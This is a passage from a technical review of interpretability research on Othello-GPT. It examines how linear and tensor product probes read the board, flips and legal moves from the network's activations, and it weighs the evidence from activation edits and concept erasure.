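About 47% of tiles are empty, averaged over a game. They are easy to recognise from the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, after the first attention layer alone, a linear probe separates empty from occupied tiles with 98.9% accuracy. Suppose that a probe labels all empty tiles correctly and tosses a coin for the colour of every disc. Its accuracy is then

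$$0.47 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.53 \approx 0.73.$$

This is already close to 75%. Reversing the same arithmetic gives an estimate of how often a probe gets a disc's colour right, assuming it makes no mistakes about empty tiles.

| Probe or classifier | All tiles | Discs only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, absolute labels, random network (Li and colleagues, best layer) | 73.3% | 50% |
| Linear, absolute labels (Nanda and colleagues, best layer) | 75.0% | 53% |
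| Linear, absolute labels (Li and colleagues, best layer) | 79.6% | 62% |
| Placement description, nonlinear, absolute labels (Garg) | 80% | 63% |
| Linear, relative labels, layer 1 (Nanda and colleagues) | 90.9% | 83% |
| Linear, relative labels, layer 7 (Nanda and colleagues) | 99.6% | 99% |

Garg directly measured the accuracy of the placement description on occupied tiles and found 64%, close to the estimate. On the same scale, the linear probe with absolute labels gets roughly half of the discs right. Even the higher accuracy reported by Li and colleagues is no better than a list of who placed each disc would achieve.

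A probe on the network, which tracks flips, does worse than a list that ignores them because the list records who placed each disc, and that player's colour is often still the disc's colour. Garg's description records the placer relative to the player to move, so a classifier must combine the placer with the turn to predict absolute labels. A nonlinear classifier can do this and reaches 80%, while a linear classifier runs into the same exclusive-or problem as before and gets 76%. Relative labels don't require this combination, and with them the linear and nonlinear classifiers differ by only one percentage point.

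The linear probe's 74.5% is therefore more fairly compared with the linear floor of 76% than with the nonlinear classifier's 80%. The probe still falls about two points short of that floor, but the gap may come from fitting 512 inputs per tile on few examples, so it deserves little weight. The sounder conclusion is that a linear classifier with absolute labels gains nothing from the activations beyond what is in the placement record. This agrees with the earlier finding that adding the activations to that record did not help such a classifier.

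Accuracy with absolute labels stays within a percentage point of 75% from the first layer to the last in the results of both Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues. Accuracy with relative labels rises over the same layers, as the network corrects nearly all of its remaining errors about which discs belong to the player to move. This also suggests that the network isn't gradually building up a linear record of black and white, because accuracy with absolute labels would then rise with depth too.

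### Where accuracy drops and what the tests leave out

Nanda and colleagues found that the probes' accuracy falls near the end of the game. An average over the whole game doesn't show this drop. They also looked for the earliest layer at which the probes get all 64 tiles right, and late in the game a growing share of positions had no such layer.

They offer two explanations for the drop in accuracy late in the game and do not choose between them. Other cues may be enough to predict legal moves at that stage, so the network never learned to compute the full board there. Or the network may be unable to compute the board reliably, and so have learned to use other cues. Either way, part of the drop probably comes from the larger number of discs and flips. The board holds 14 discs after 10 moves and 59 after 55, so a probe that was equally reliable for every disc would still get about four times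 as many tiles wrong in the later position. Discs placed early also have more time to flip, and each flip is another chance for the network to get the tile wrong.

Some of the apparent errors could also come from wrong labels, if Nanda and colleagues' test games included passes. They define relative labels by whether the move number is odd or even, which goes wrong after a pass, as explained earlier, and passes tend to come late in the game. The effect on the average cannot be large, because *From States to Dynamics* took the player to move from a replay of each game, which handles passes correctly, and its probes did no better than those of Nanda and colleagues.

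Accuracy also varies between tiles, and an average over tiles can hide this. A disc in a corner can never flip, because the opponent can't enclose it on both sides. The discs on the four centre tiles are there from the start and can flip many times. Corners are easy in that respect, but, as the previous section noted, they give a probe few discs to learn from. A probe that had learned little about a corner's colours could still score well there by answering "empty", and each corner is only one of the 64 tiles in the average.

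Measured accuracy also depends on which positions are tested. Nanda's first probes skipped the first and last five moves of each game. This removed some of the late positions where the later paper found accuracy lowest, so his early figures are somewhat inflated. Later tests leave out much less. *From States to Dynamics* drops only the first position of each game, where the activation vector is about 300 units long, compared with about 23 elsewhere. Garg drops only the final move, which accounts for 1.6% of the examples, because the network reads at most 59 moves.

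These tests are also limited to random legal play, the same kind of game that trained the networks. In the game collection behind *From States to Dynamics*, one of the four opening moves starts only 10.8% of the games, rather than the 25% expected from symmetry. The paper warns that this imbalance can skew figures for single tiles. It seems to have little effect on the average over the board, since four teams using different samples, and in one case a different network, measured accuracies between 98.6% and 99.6% for the best linear probe with relative labels.

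## How the tile directions are arranged, and whether the model uses them

A linear probe with relative labels learns three directions for each tile, or 192 for the whole board. The probe's accuracy does not show how these directions relate to one another or whether Othello-GPT uses them to predict moves.

### Two contrasts per tile

A tile's three directions hold only two independent pieces of information. The softmax function compares the three scores with each other, so adding the same vector to all three directions raises every score equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Nanda used this to reduce the three directions to two contrasts. With relative labels they are

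$$u = w_{\text{mine}} - w_{\text{theirs}}, \qquad e = w_{\text{empty}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{mine}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{theirs}}.$$

The first direction, $u$, is the mine-versus-theirs direction from the earlier sections, and the second, $e$, contrasts empty with occupied. Nanda concedes that weighting mine and theirs equally in $e$ "isn't that principled", but the choice matters little because any other pair of weights that adds up to one changes $e$ only by a multiple of $u$.

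The two contrasts reproduce every verdict of the original probe, because they determine the odds between each pair of labels:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{mine})}{p(\text{theirs})} = u\cdot x, \qquad \log\frac{p(\text{empty})}{p(\text{mine})} = e\cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,u\cdot x, \qquad \log\frac{p(\text{empty})}{p(\text{theirs})} = e\cdot x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u\cdot x$$

The probe labels a tile empty when $e \cdot x$ is larger than half the absolute value of $u \cdot x$. Otherwise, it labels the tile mine or theirs according to the sign of $u \cdot x$.

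Nanda also used the contrasts to interpret the input weights of neuron 1393. The weights seem to detect an empty C0 as well as the pattern on D1 and E2 he had noticed in the neuron's activity. This is a first sign that parts of the network take their input along the directions the probe found.

Two dimensions for each of 64 tiles come to 128 of the residual stream's 512, which Nanda calls "a major investment" for a network that also has other things to store. The model probably uses fewer. The four centre tiles are never empty and need only one contrast each, which brings the count to 124. The directions also do not have to be perpendicular. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, though this causes some interference between them. Nanda suspects that Othello-GPT uses this technique, called superposition, here.

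### Empty as "not yet played"

The empty contrast is much easier to compute than the mine-versus-theirs contrast, because a tile outside the centre is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared in the record. Attention heads can collect this information in a single step by copying it from earlier positions.

Nanda and colleagues found this step in the network's weights. When an attention head draws on an earlier position, it passes the vector there through two weight matrices, $V$ and $O$, and adds the result to the current position in proportion to its attention. For a move $m$ with embedding $E_m$, the vector that head $h$ of the first layer writes is

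$$\text{played}_h(m) = E_m V_h O_h .$$

They compared this vector with the probe's empty direction for the same tile, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average over the 60 playable tiles was −0.862. Unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so the vector for "someone played f5" points nearly opposite to the probe's direction for "f5 is empty".

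In a second test, Nanda and colleagues took 4,569 partial games containing a given move, such as A4, and replaced that move with another that kept the game legal. They measured how much each first-layer head's output changed the probe's probability that A4 was empty. Different heads changed this probability depending on who had played A4, because some heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is and others only to the opponent's moves.

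This fits the finding that a probe can separate empty from occupied tiles with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads have run. A probe that also distinguishes mine from theirs reaches 99% only after five full layers.

### Building the directions from shared parts

An ordinary linear probe learns a separate direction for each combination of tile and label, with nothing connecting "c3 is mine" to "c3 is theirs" or to "d3 is mine". Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether one set of vectors for tiles and another for labels can generate all 192 directions.

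Their probe uses a scheme that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in a neural network. Each tile $s$ has a vector $r_s$ and each label $c$ has a vector $f_c$. Multiplying a tile's vector by the vector of its current label $y(s)$ gives a matrix, and the sum of these matrices over all tiles, the binding matrix, records the whole board:

$$B = \sum_{s} r_s\, f_{y(s)}^{\top}$$

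To find out which label a tile has, one computes $r_s^{\top} B f_c$ for each label and takes the highest score. Suppose the board had only two tiles, d4 with the vector $(1, 0)$ and e4 with $(0, 1)$, and that the labels had the vectors $(1, 0)$ for empty, $(0, 1)$ for mine and $(0, -1)$ for theirs. If d4 is mine and e4 is empty, then

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For d4, the scores are 0 for empty, 1 for mine and −1 for theirs. For e4 they are 1, 0 and 0, so both tiles are read correctly. This is exact when the tile vectors are perpendicular, which for 64 tiles requires vectors of at least 64 numbers. With shorter vectors, the tiles overlap, and the other tiles interfere with each tile's scores.

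The probe applies the scheme to Othello-GPT's activations in three steps:

1. A linear map $M$ turns the 512 activations into a binding matrix.
2. The probe multiplies this matrix by a tile's vector on one side and a label's vector on the other, which gives one score for each label.
3. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities.

Training adjusts the map, the 64 tile vectors, and the three label vectors together while the network stays frozen. With 52 numbers per tile and 2 per label, the probe reached 99% accuracy after layer 7.

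Each label needs at least two numbers. With only one, a tile's three scores would be the three labels' numbers multiplied by the same quantity, and the label with the middle number could never score highest. In the trained probe, the label vectors differ mainly along an axis that separates empty from occupied tiles, and secondarily along one that separates mine from theirs. These are the same two contrasts that Nanda had constructed by hand.

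The separate linear directions follow from the probe's parameters. Let $M_{ij}$ be the 512 weights that produce the entry of $B$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Then

$$r_s^{\top} B f_c = \sum_{i,j} r_{s,i}\, f_{c,j}\, (M_{ij} \cdot x) = \tilde{w}_{s,c} \cdot x, \qquad \text{with} \quad \tilde{w}_{s,c} = \sum_{i,j} r_{s,i}\, f_{c,j}\, M_{ij}.$$

The tensor product probe is therefore also a linear probe, but its 192 directions are all mixtures of the same 104 vectors ($52 \times 2$). Lee and colleagues compared these directions with those of an independently trained linear probe, after removing the component that the softmax ignores. With 64 numbers per tile, the two sets agreed almost perfectly. This was expected, because each tile can then have its own coordinate, which makes the probe equivalent to an ordinary linear probe. With 56 numbers per tile, where some overlap is unavoidable, the agreement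 was still close.

Lee and colleagues stress that their probe needs far fewer parameters than the linear one. But most of the reduction comes from dropping the redundant third direction of each tile, which an ordinary linear probe could also do.

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear, three directions per tile | 98,304 |
| Linear, two contrasts per tile | 65,536 |
| Tensor product, one vector per tile (52 numbers) | 56,582 |
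| Tensor product, separate vectors for rows and columns (8 numbers each) | 65,670 |

Compared with the two-contrast probe, the version with one vector per tile saves about 14%, and the version with separate rows and columns saves nothing. If 104 vectors are enough to recover the board with 99% accuracy, the board takes up somewhat fewer dimensions of the residual stream than Nanda's 128.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the 192 directions lie in a small subspace, in which case any method of compression would do as well. They compressed the ordinary linear probe with a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps the $k$ directions that account for most of its weights. With about as many parameters as the tensor product probe ($k = 80$), it reached only 85% accuracy. It needed $k = 120$, or about 50% more parameters, to reach 99%. This comparison favours the tensor product probe,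 because Lee and colleagues trained that probe within its limits but truncated the linear probe after training, without retraining it. A linear probe trained from the start with the same number of shared directions would be a fairer comparison.

The arrangement of the tile vectors is the stronger evidence for shared structure. It resembles the board, even though the probe received no information about which tiles are adjacent. For each tile with n neighbours on the board, Lee and colleagues found the n nearest tile vectors. About 60% of these belonged to true neighbours, and most of the rest belonged to tiles on the same row, column or diagonal. The distance between two tiles in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were.

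Some of this resemblance would appear in any network that stored Othello positions, because the states of nearby tiles are correlated. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on synthetic activations, built by adding up a random vector for each tile and its label. Distance explained 24% of the variance for this probe, and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly coloured tiles. The difference between 54% and 24% must come from Othello-GPT's activations, but not necessarily from the way it stores the board. Unlike the synthetic activations, Othello-GPT's also contain other features that follow the board's layout, such as which tiles are legal moves.

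The tile vectors are also not unique, because a matching change to the map $M$ can cancel a change to all of them. Every score then stays the same, but the angles between tiles can change. Lee and colleagues claim only that the linear directions have a shared structure that a probe can factor out, not that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for tiles and labels.

### Removing a tile's directions

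A network could keep more than one linear record of the same tile, and a probe might not find them all. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a probe for each tile on the activations after layer 5, using 50,000 games, and the probes reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 others. They then removed each activation vector's component in the plane spanned by the differences between the tile's three directions, which is also the plane spanned by $u$ and $e$. New probes trained on what was left reached 33%. Singh and colleagues call this "as good as random" and conclude that the network has only one linear representation of the board.

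A trained probe should score above 33%, the rate for random guessing among three labels, even if it can find no information about the tile. The scores on Nanda and colleagues' random network are also too low by this standard. Always giving the most common label scores about 46% in the games of *How High Is 0.6?*, and a probe that can use the move number can do better. Deleting two of 512 dimensions would remove little information about the move number. If Singh and colleagues deleted only the directions of the tile in question, the activations also still contained the states of the other 63 tiles. These help somewhat to predict the missing one, since a move flips whole runs of discs and so tends to give neighbours the same colour.

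A score of 33% is therefore too low for a probe that has merely lost its information. There are at least two possible explanations. Singh and colleagues may have averaged the accuracy over the three labels instead of over all tiles. A probe that always gives the same answer would then score one third, and the result would support their interpretation. Or the second probe may have failed to train properly, and then its score would be little evidence about the network.

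It would also be mathematically surprising if one round of deletion removed everything. A linear probe does no better than a fixed guess only if the average activation is the same whether the tile is mine, theirs or empty. Deleting the first probe's directions does not guarantee this, because the averages may also differ along directions that probe did not need. Iterative nullspace projection, a standard method of erasing a concept, therefore trains a new probe after each deletion and repeats the process until the new probe does no better than a fixed guess. Reporting accuracy for each label, and running a second round of deletion if the new probe still beat a fixed guess, would settle what the 33% means.

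Nanda had expected some redundancy because Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero and so penalises a network that keeps information in only one place. But a network can also withstand dropout with a single direction spread over many of the 512 entries.

### The same directions under different rules

The tile directions could be tied to the exact rules of Othello, or they could be a more general way of storing a board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, investigated this by training networks of Othello-GPT's size on mixtures of two games. One game was always ordinary Othello, called Classic, or one of these variants:

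- In NoMidFlip, the starting position and the legal moves follow the usual rules, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed run.
- In DelFlank, a player may move next to any disc of their own colour, and enclosed discs disappear instead of flipping. The starting discs are also spread out.
- In Iago, the rules are those of Othello, but a scrambled vocabulary assigns each token to a different tile.

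Chawla and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each game on the mixed network's activations and compared the directions that probes for different games found for the same tile and label. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the average cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank it was about 0.67, and for Classic and Iago about 0.03, no higher than for random directions.

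Two sets of directions can differ and still have the same internal arrangement. To test for this, Chawla and colleagues looked for the rotation of the 512-dimensional space that best aligned one game's probe with the other's. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so a good fit means that the tile directions are arranged similarly in both games. Rotations are flexible enough to bring even random probes to a similarity of 0.68, so that is the baseline. After rotation, the similarity between the Classic and DelFlank probes exceeded 0.90 in most layers, and the similarity between the Classic and Iago probes reached 0.98.

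The rotation between Classic and Iago worked on the probes and also on the network's activations. Chawla and colleagues fed the network Classic games, rotated the activations at one layer, and measured how well the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves. Rotating at any of the first seven layers gave predictions nearly as good as those for real Iago games.

The Classic and Iago directions are unrelated before rotation, so the network seems to store the two boards in different places. Their similarity after rotation does not show that the network uses one board for both vocabularies. The games are identical apart from the names of the moves, so a network that learned two separate boards would probably arrange them in the same way too. The comparison with NoMidFlip is better evidence of sharing, since those directions coincide without any rotation.

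Classic and NoMidFlip differ in their mine and theirs directions. Their empty directions are nearly identical, as expected if empty means "not yet played", because both games fill a tile permanently. For the other labels, Chawla and colleagues calculated how often the two sets of rules disagree about a tile after a sequence of moves legal in both games. Tiles with more disagreement had less similar directions, and disagreement explained 95% of the variation in similarity between tiles by layer 8, up from 35% at layer 5. Part of this relationship follows from the labels themselves, since two probes trained on the same answers for a tile tend to find the same direction.

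The network also stores which of the two games is in progress. Chawla and colleagues traced this signal to a short path through layers 4 and 5 and changed it in positions that could have come from either game. Among moves legal in exactly one game, Classic's share of the probability was 0.48 before the change, rose to 0.68 when they pushed the signal towards Classic, and fell to 0.01 when they pushed it towards NoMidFlip. The network therefore represents the board in largely the same way for both games and uses a small separate signal to determine how to apply that representation.

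### Changing the board by adding a direction

None of these comparisons shows that Othello-GPT uses the tile directions, which takes an edit to the activations. Nanda's first edits took the activation vector $x$ after layer 4 and reversed its component along the mine-versus-theirs direction of one tile, scaled to length one:

$$x' = x - (1 + k)\,(u \cdot x)\,u$$

With $k = 1$, this flips the component's sign without changing its size. In the first position Nanda tried, that setting changed the predicted moves to those of the altered board. Other positions needed a larger $k$ or an edit after layer 3. The newly legal moves were usually somewhat less probable than the moves that had been legal from the start, and editing two discs at once had a weaker effect. Nanda calls the edits the weakest part of his investigation because he looked only at individual cases.

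Nanda and colleagues then ran a systematic test and simplified the edit. Instead of reversing a component, they added the probe's direction for the desired label at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{\text{label}}$$

Adding the mine direction turns an opposing disc into one of the mover's own. Adding the empty direction erases a disc, which Li and colleagues had not tried. The test had 1,000 cases and used the same measure as in 2022, the average number of errors per case.

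| Edit | No edit (null intervention) | Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe | Adding a tile direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flipped discs, adding a fixed vector works about as well as gradient descent. The difference of 0.02, or 20 errors in 1,000 positions, should not matter much. The result is important because this method, unlike gradient descent, cannot search for a change that happens to satisfy the probe. The later layers must therefore already respond to that direction as they would to a change on the board.

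The edit also works late in the game, where the probes are less accurate. In 1,000 positions after move 30, it reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Like the gradient method, it must cover enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may repair the effects of an edit to fewer layers, as researchers have observed in language models.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with linear and tensor product probes, and also changed several tiles at once by adding several vectors. The errors stayed close to zero. But they tried every combination of ten strengths per edit in each test position, so the results show that suitable strengths exist, which is an easier test to pass than one where the strengths are fixed in advance.

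Chawla and colleagues used the same kind of edit to test whether a network trained on two games represents the board the same way for both. They edited positions from one game with the directions found for the other, and the network's predictions followed the edits almost as well as with the matching directions. This was true even for Classic and DelFlank, whose directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.67. However, a vector with that similarity still has a large component along the correct direction, which could be enough when a strong edit is made at all eight layers. This result is therefore weaker evidence of a shared board representation than the near-identical directions of Classic and NoMidFlip.

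Hazineh and colleagues measured which layers' encoding of the board affects the network's output. They ran the network on a position followed by each of two possible moves, A and B. They then edited the activations after B so that the probe decoded the board after A, and checked whether the output became similar to the real output after A. In their eight-layer network, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although the probe was nearly at its most accurate there. The network has probably already worked out the legal moves by those layers, so the edit comes too late.

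A four-layer network with one attention head behaved much like the eight-layer one. In the one-layer network, editing the board hardly shifted the predictions toward the moves legal on the edited board. Hazineh and colleagues concluded that this network does not use its board to choose moves, although a linear probe can read it. But if they edited the activations where the probe was trained, after the network's only layer, then only the final linear map to the move scores came after the edit. A linear map cannot compute whether a move is legal, because that depends on combinations of tiles, so the edit could not have produced the right moves even if the network had used the board inside that layer.

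## Flipped tiles and legal tiles as linear features

Linear probes can read both the board and which discs the latest move flipped from Othello-GPT's activations. Nanda and colleagues trained probes for the flips and also measured how early in the network the legal moves become readable. A program that follows the rules of Othello would work out the flips, then the board, then the legal moves, but Othello-GPT follows this order only in part.

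### Reading the flips

The probe for flips has two labels per tile, flipped and not flipped. A move flips only a few of the 64 tiles, which makes plain accuracy a poor measure. If a move flips three discs, a probe that always answers "not flipped" is right on 95% of tiles and has found nothing. Nanda and colleagues therefore report the F1 score, which gives no credit for tiles that the probe correctly leaves alone:

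$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of flipped tiles the probe finds, $FP$ the number of unflipped tiles it wrongly marks as flipped, and $FN$ the number of flipped tiles it misses. A probe that always answers "not flipped" scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 100%. The second row of the table is calculated from the first and counts both kinds of mistake.

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
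|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score (%) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| Mistakes per 100 flips found | 68 | 33 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

As with the relative board labels, the table reads the published column $x^0$ as "after layer 1".

The current board and the latest move do not always determine which discs were flipped. Suppose the latest disc landed on c1, and d1, e1 and f1 now hold discs of the same colour. The move may have flipped d1 alone, or d1 and e1, or neither if it captured discs along another line. The final position is the same in each case, so a perfect probe for flips needs information from before the move. The board and the latest move still allow a rough guess, since flipped discs always have the mover's colour and often lie close to the new disc. Part of the score after layer 1 may come from these cues.

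### What a flip does to relative labels

Under mine and theirs labels, each move changes the label of every disc except the ones it flips, whereas under black and white labels, only the flipped discs change labels.

In the earlier four-move game, for example, Black plays d3 and flips only d4. The discs on d5, e4 and f5 change from mine to theirs, and those on e5 and f6 change from theirs to mine, but d4 stays theirs.

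One formula covers all of these cases. Let $m_t$ be 1 for a tile that is mine, −1 for theirs and 0 for empty. Let $f_t$ be 1 if the latest move flipped the tile and 0 otherwise, and let $a_t$ be 1 for the tile where the new disc landed. Then

$$m_t = -m_{t-1} - 2f_t - a_t.$$

For an unflipped disc only the first term matters, and the label changes sign. For a flipped disc $m_{t-1} = -1$, so the first term gives $+1$ and the second brings it back to $-1$. The new disc goes from 0 to −1, because it belongs to the player who has just moved. (If the opponent has to pass, the turn doesn't change, and unflipped discs keep their labels while flipped ones go from theirs to mine.)

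In this formula, a flip is a push towards "theirs" on one tile, and there are signs of such a push in the network. In one game that Nanda examined, the MLP layers' outputs had little effect on the mine-versus-theirs contrast of most tiles but a strong effect on that of a stripe of discs the opponent had just captured. Singh and colleagues looked for neurons that fire when the latest move has flipped G2. Of the four best matches, two push towards "G2 is theirs", and the other two do something else related to G2.

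David Cao, Sai Sumedh Hindupur and Demba Ba, in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the effect of single flips on a larger scale. They collected 1,000 positions in which a move flips exactly one disc, 40 for each move number from 10 to 34. For each, they found another legal move for the same player that leaves this disc alone and changes nothing on any line through it. The disc should be theirs after the flipping move and mine after the alternative. On average, the output of a tensor product probe after the sixth layer differed by 14 logits between the two moves, which is a very large difference because logits are in units of log-odds. The comparison uses only legal continuations and does not edit the activations.

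### Subtracting the flipped direction

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the flipped direction affects the network's predictions. They randomly chose one disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the probe's flipped direction for that tile from the activations. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. The predictions averaged 0.486 errors per position, compared with 1.686 for the null intervention.

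The edit removes about 71% of the errors. Adding a mine or theirs direction, as in the previous section, removed 96%, though from a higher starting point of 2.723. The flipped direction has a weaker effect than the board directions, as expected if the later layers choose moves mainly from the board and use the flips to update it.

Every flipped disc is theirs, so a probe trained to find flips can pick up part of the "theirs" direction of the same tile. Subtracting the probe's direction would then move the tile away from "theirs" directly, partly repeating the earlier edit. Jim Maar (2025) found this overlap in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* and made his flipped directions perpendicular to the "theirs" directions before using them. Repeating the edit of Nanda and colleagues with directions adjusted in this way would show how much of the effect comes from the flips themselves.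 Until then, 0.486 is good evidence that the direction matters but poor evidence that a separate flipped feature causes the effect.

### Why the network cannot add up flips one move at a time

The formula for $m_t$ can be read as a procedure that starts with the opening position and, for each move, swaps the labels, pushes the flipped discs towards "theirs" and adds the new disc. Othello-GPT can't carry out this procedure for a whole game, even though its activations contain a flipped feature.

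Computing $f_t$ is difficult because it depends on the previous board. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them beforehand, and this depends on all the earlier flips. An attention head can copy the exact board from position $t-1$ only in the layer after the one that completes it, so each move needs at least one more layer, and the network has only eight. Nanda and colleagues therefore call the flipped feature unexpected and treat it as a hint about how the network computes the rest of the board.

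A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and colleagues, concluded that any information the network uses about past boards must be only partly worked out.

The network might compute the board in parallel, because a disc belongs to whoever most recently placed or flipped it. If the network stored a correct list of the tiles flipped by each earlier move, attention heads in a single layer could find the latest move that touched each tile and copy the disc's owner from it. These lists depend on earlier boards, so the network can't begin with correct ones, but it can begin with approximate lists and improve both the lists and the board from layer to layer.

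In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Zhengfu He, Xuyang Ge and colleagues traced how the model computed one early flip. First-layer attention retrieved three consecutive moves that lay on one line, along with which player had made each. The second layer's MLP then combined them like an AND gate and registered that the middle disc had flipped. This method needs only a record of who played where, not the earlier board, and it is correct as long as no other move has changed those discs in the meantime.

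Lin and colleagues found a cruder rule in a second-layer neuron. If a player has just moved on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It does this regardless of who owned B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and the correct labels then emerge in later layers than usual.

Maar also describes how the model carries the board forward. Attention heads copy the colours of discs from recent positions, as the previous layer represented them, and use roughly the last ten moves to correct errors. In one example, the activations at move 18 marked D3 as white, but the flip of D3 to black at move 16 corrected this. To test how much of the attention output this account explains, he kept only the part of the residual stream along the flipped, mine and theirs directions and the average activation, ran the attention layer on it, and compared the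 resulting board with the one from the full attention output. The two boards agreed on 81.8% of the occupied tiles over 64,000 games. This is far above chance, but the disagreement shows that the account leaves out something the heads use.

### Legal tiles at the last layer

Whether a linear probe can read the legal tiles is a question with an uninteresting answer at one end of the network. In the design of Li and colleagues, the move scores are a linear map of the last layer's vector. Apart from a rescaling of the whole vector, the score of tile $a$ is

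$$z_a = w_a \cdot x^{8},$$

where $w_a$ is the output direction of that tile. Training makes the score high for legal tiles and low for illegal ones. A network that predicts legal moves well must therefore have a linear code for legality at the last layer, whatever it does before that. The only open question there is how well it predicts, and it does so very well. When Cao, Hindupur and Ba let the network generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its own predictions, 885 games contained no illegal move at all, which works out at about one illegal move in 500.

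### Why legality is not a weighted sum of the board

Linear decoding of legal tiles becomes informative at earlier layers because legality is not a linear function of the board labels. A legal tile must be empty and allow a capture along at least one line. A weighted sum with a cut-off can check a single line, for example by giving one point each for "b1 is theirs" and "c1 is mine" and requiring both, but it is not enough in general when there are two lines.

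Suppose four boards differ only in the discs on b1, c1, a2 and a3. On all four, d1, a4 and the corner a1 are empty, and a move at a1 would capture nothing along the diagonal.

| Board | b1 | c1 | a2 | a3 | Move on a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | theirs | mine | mine | theirs | legal, captures b1 |
| B | mine | theirs | theirs | mine | legal, captures a2 |
| C | theirs | theirs | mine | mine | illegal |
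| D | mine | mine | theirs | theirs | illegal |

Between boards A and B, every one of the four tiles is mine once and theirs once. The same is true between C and D. Any score that adds up one weight for each tile's label must therefore satisfy

$$\text{score}(A) + \text{score}(B) = \text{score}(C) + \text{score}(D).$$

But a score that separates legal from illegal has to be above some cut-off for both A and B and below it for both C and D. That would make the left side larger, so no choice of weights works.

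A linear probe could not read legality exactly from activations that held only the mine, theirs and empty directions. So if a probe does read it exactly at some layer, the network has already combined information about the tiles, which the MLP neurons can do.

Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal, such as "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" for the tile C0, with 15 to 18 patterns for each tile. They treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and found 610 neurons that pick out a group of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. Neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers that each detect patterns for a single tile cover 75.2% of the patterns at this standard. The share rises to 90.6% if the F1 score only has to exceed 0.9 and neurons may detect patterns for more than one tile. Nanda's neuron 1393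 is one of these detectors.

Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees to the neurons and wrote the results as an OR of several ANDs, the same form as the rule for legality. In the sixth layer, trees with at most four steps explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that detect one particular line for a tile. For tiles outside the central 4 × 4 block, this cut the tile's predicted probability by more than 90% in 34% of the positions where the tile was legal along that line, but in only 8% of the positions where it was legal along a different line instead. The neurons are thus specific to lines, as the rule requires. In most positions where the tile was legal along the tested line, it still kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute to the prediction.

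### When the legal moves become readable

A quick way to look for legal moves before the last layer is to apply the network's output map to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the remaining layers. Nanda and colleagues did this after every layer and counted how often the top move was illegal. The table shows their results alongside the accuracy of the linear probes for the board.

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
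|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles labelled correctly (%) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Top move illegal (%) | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

For comparison, the same output map applied to a network with random weights gives an illegal top move 85.6% of the time. After the fifth layer, the decoded board is 99% correct, but one top move in twenty is still illegal. Over the next two layers, the rate of illegal moves falls by more than a factor of ten, though the decoded board hardly changes. The location of this drop agrees with where Lin and colleagues found most of the pattern neurons.

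After one layer, the top move is legal nearly four times in five, far more often than in the random network, so some information about legality is present very early. But the test is easy, because any legal move counts and an empty tile next to an occupied one is already a fair guess. In the games that Lin and colleagues inspected, illegal tiles of this kind often scored higher than other illegal tiles, which suggests that the network uses this cue. They also found neurons that respond mostly to the move number. These could help because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game and often legal later.

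The output map fits the last layer and may miss information that earlier layers store along other directions, so it gives a lower limit on what a linear probe could find. In the one-layer network of Hazineh and colleagues, a linear map trained for that layer gave a legal top move 94.9% of the time. This result comes from a different network, but it suggests that a probe trained on the first layer of Othello-GPT would do better than the 78.5% in the table.

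Overlapping directions can also make a probe seem to have found one feature when it is detecting another. Nanda plotted the output weights of prominent neurons in the fifth layer against his probe's empty directions and found what looked like a set of neurons that each compute whether one tile is empty. He then noticed that this made little sense. Attention heads can establish which tiles are empty in the first layer, so there was no reason for neurons to compute this again so late.

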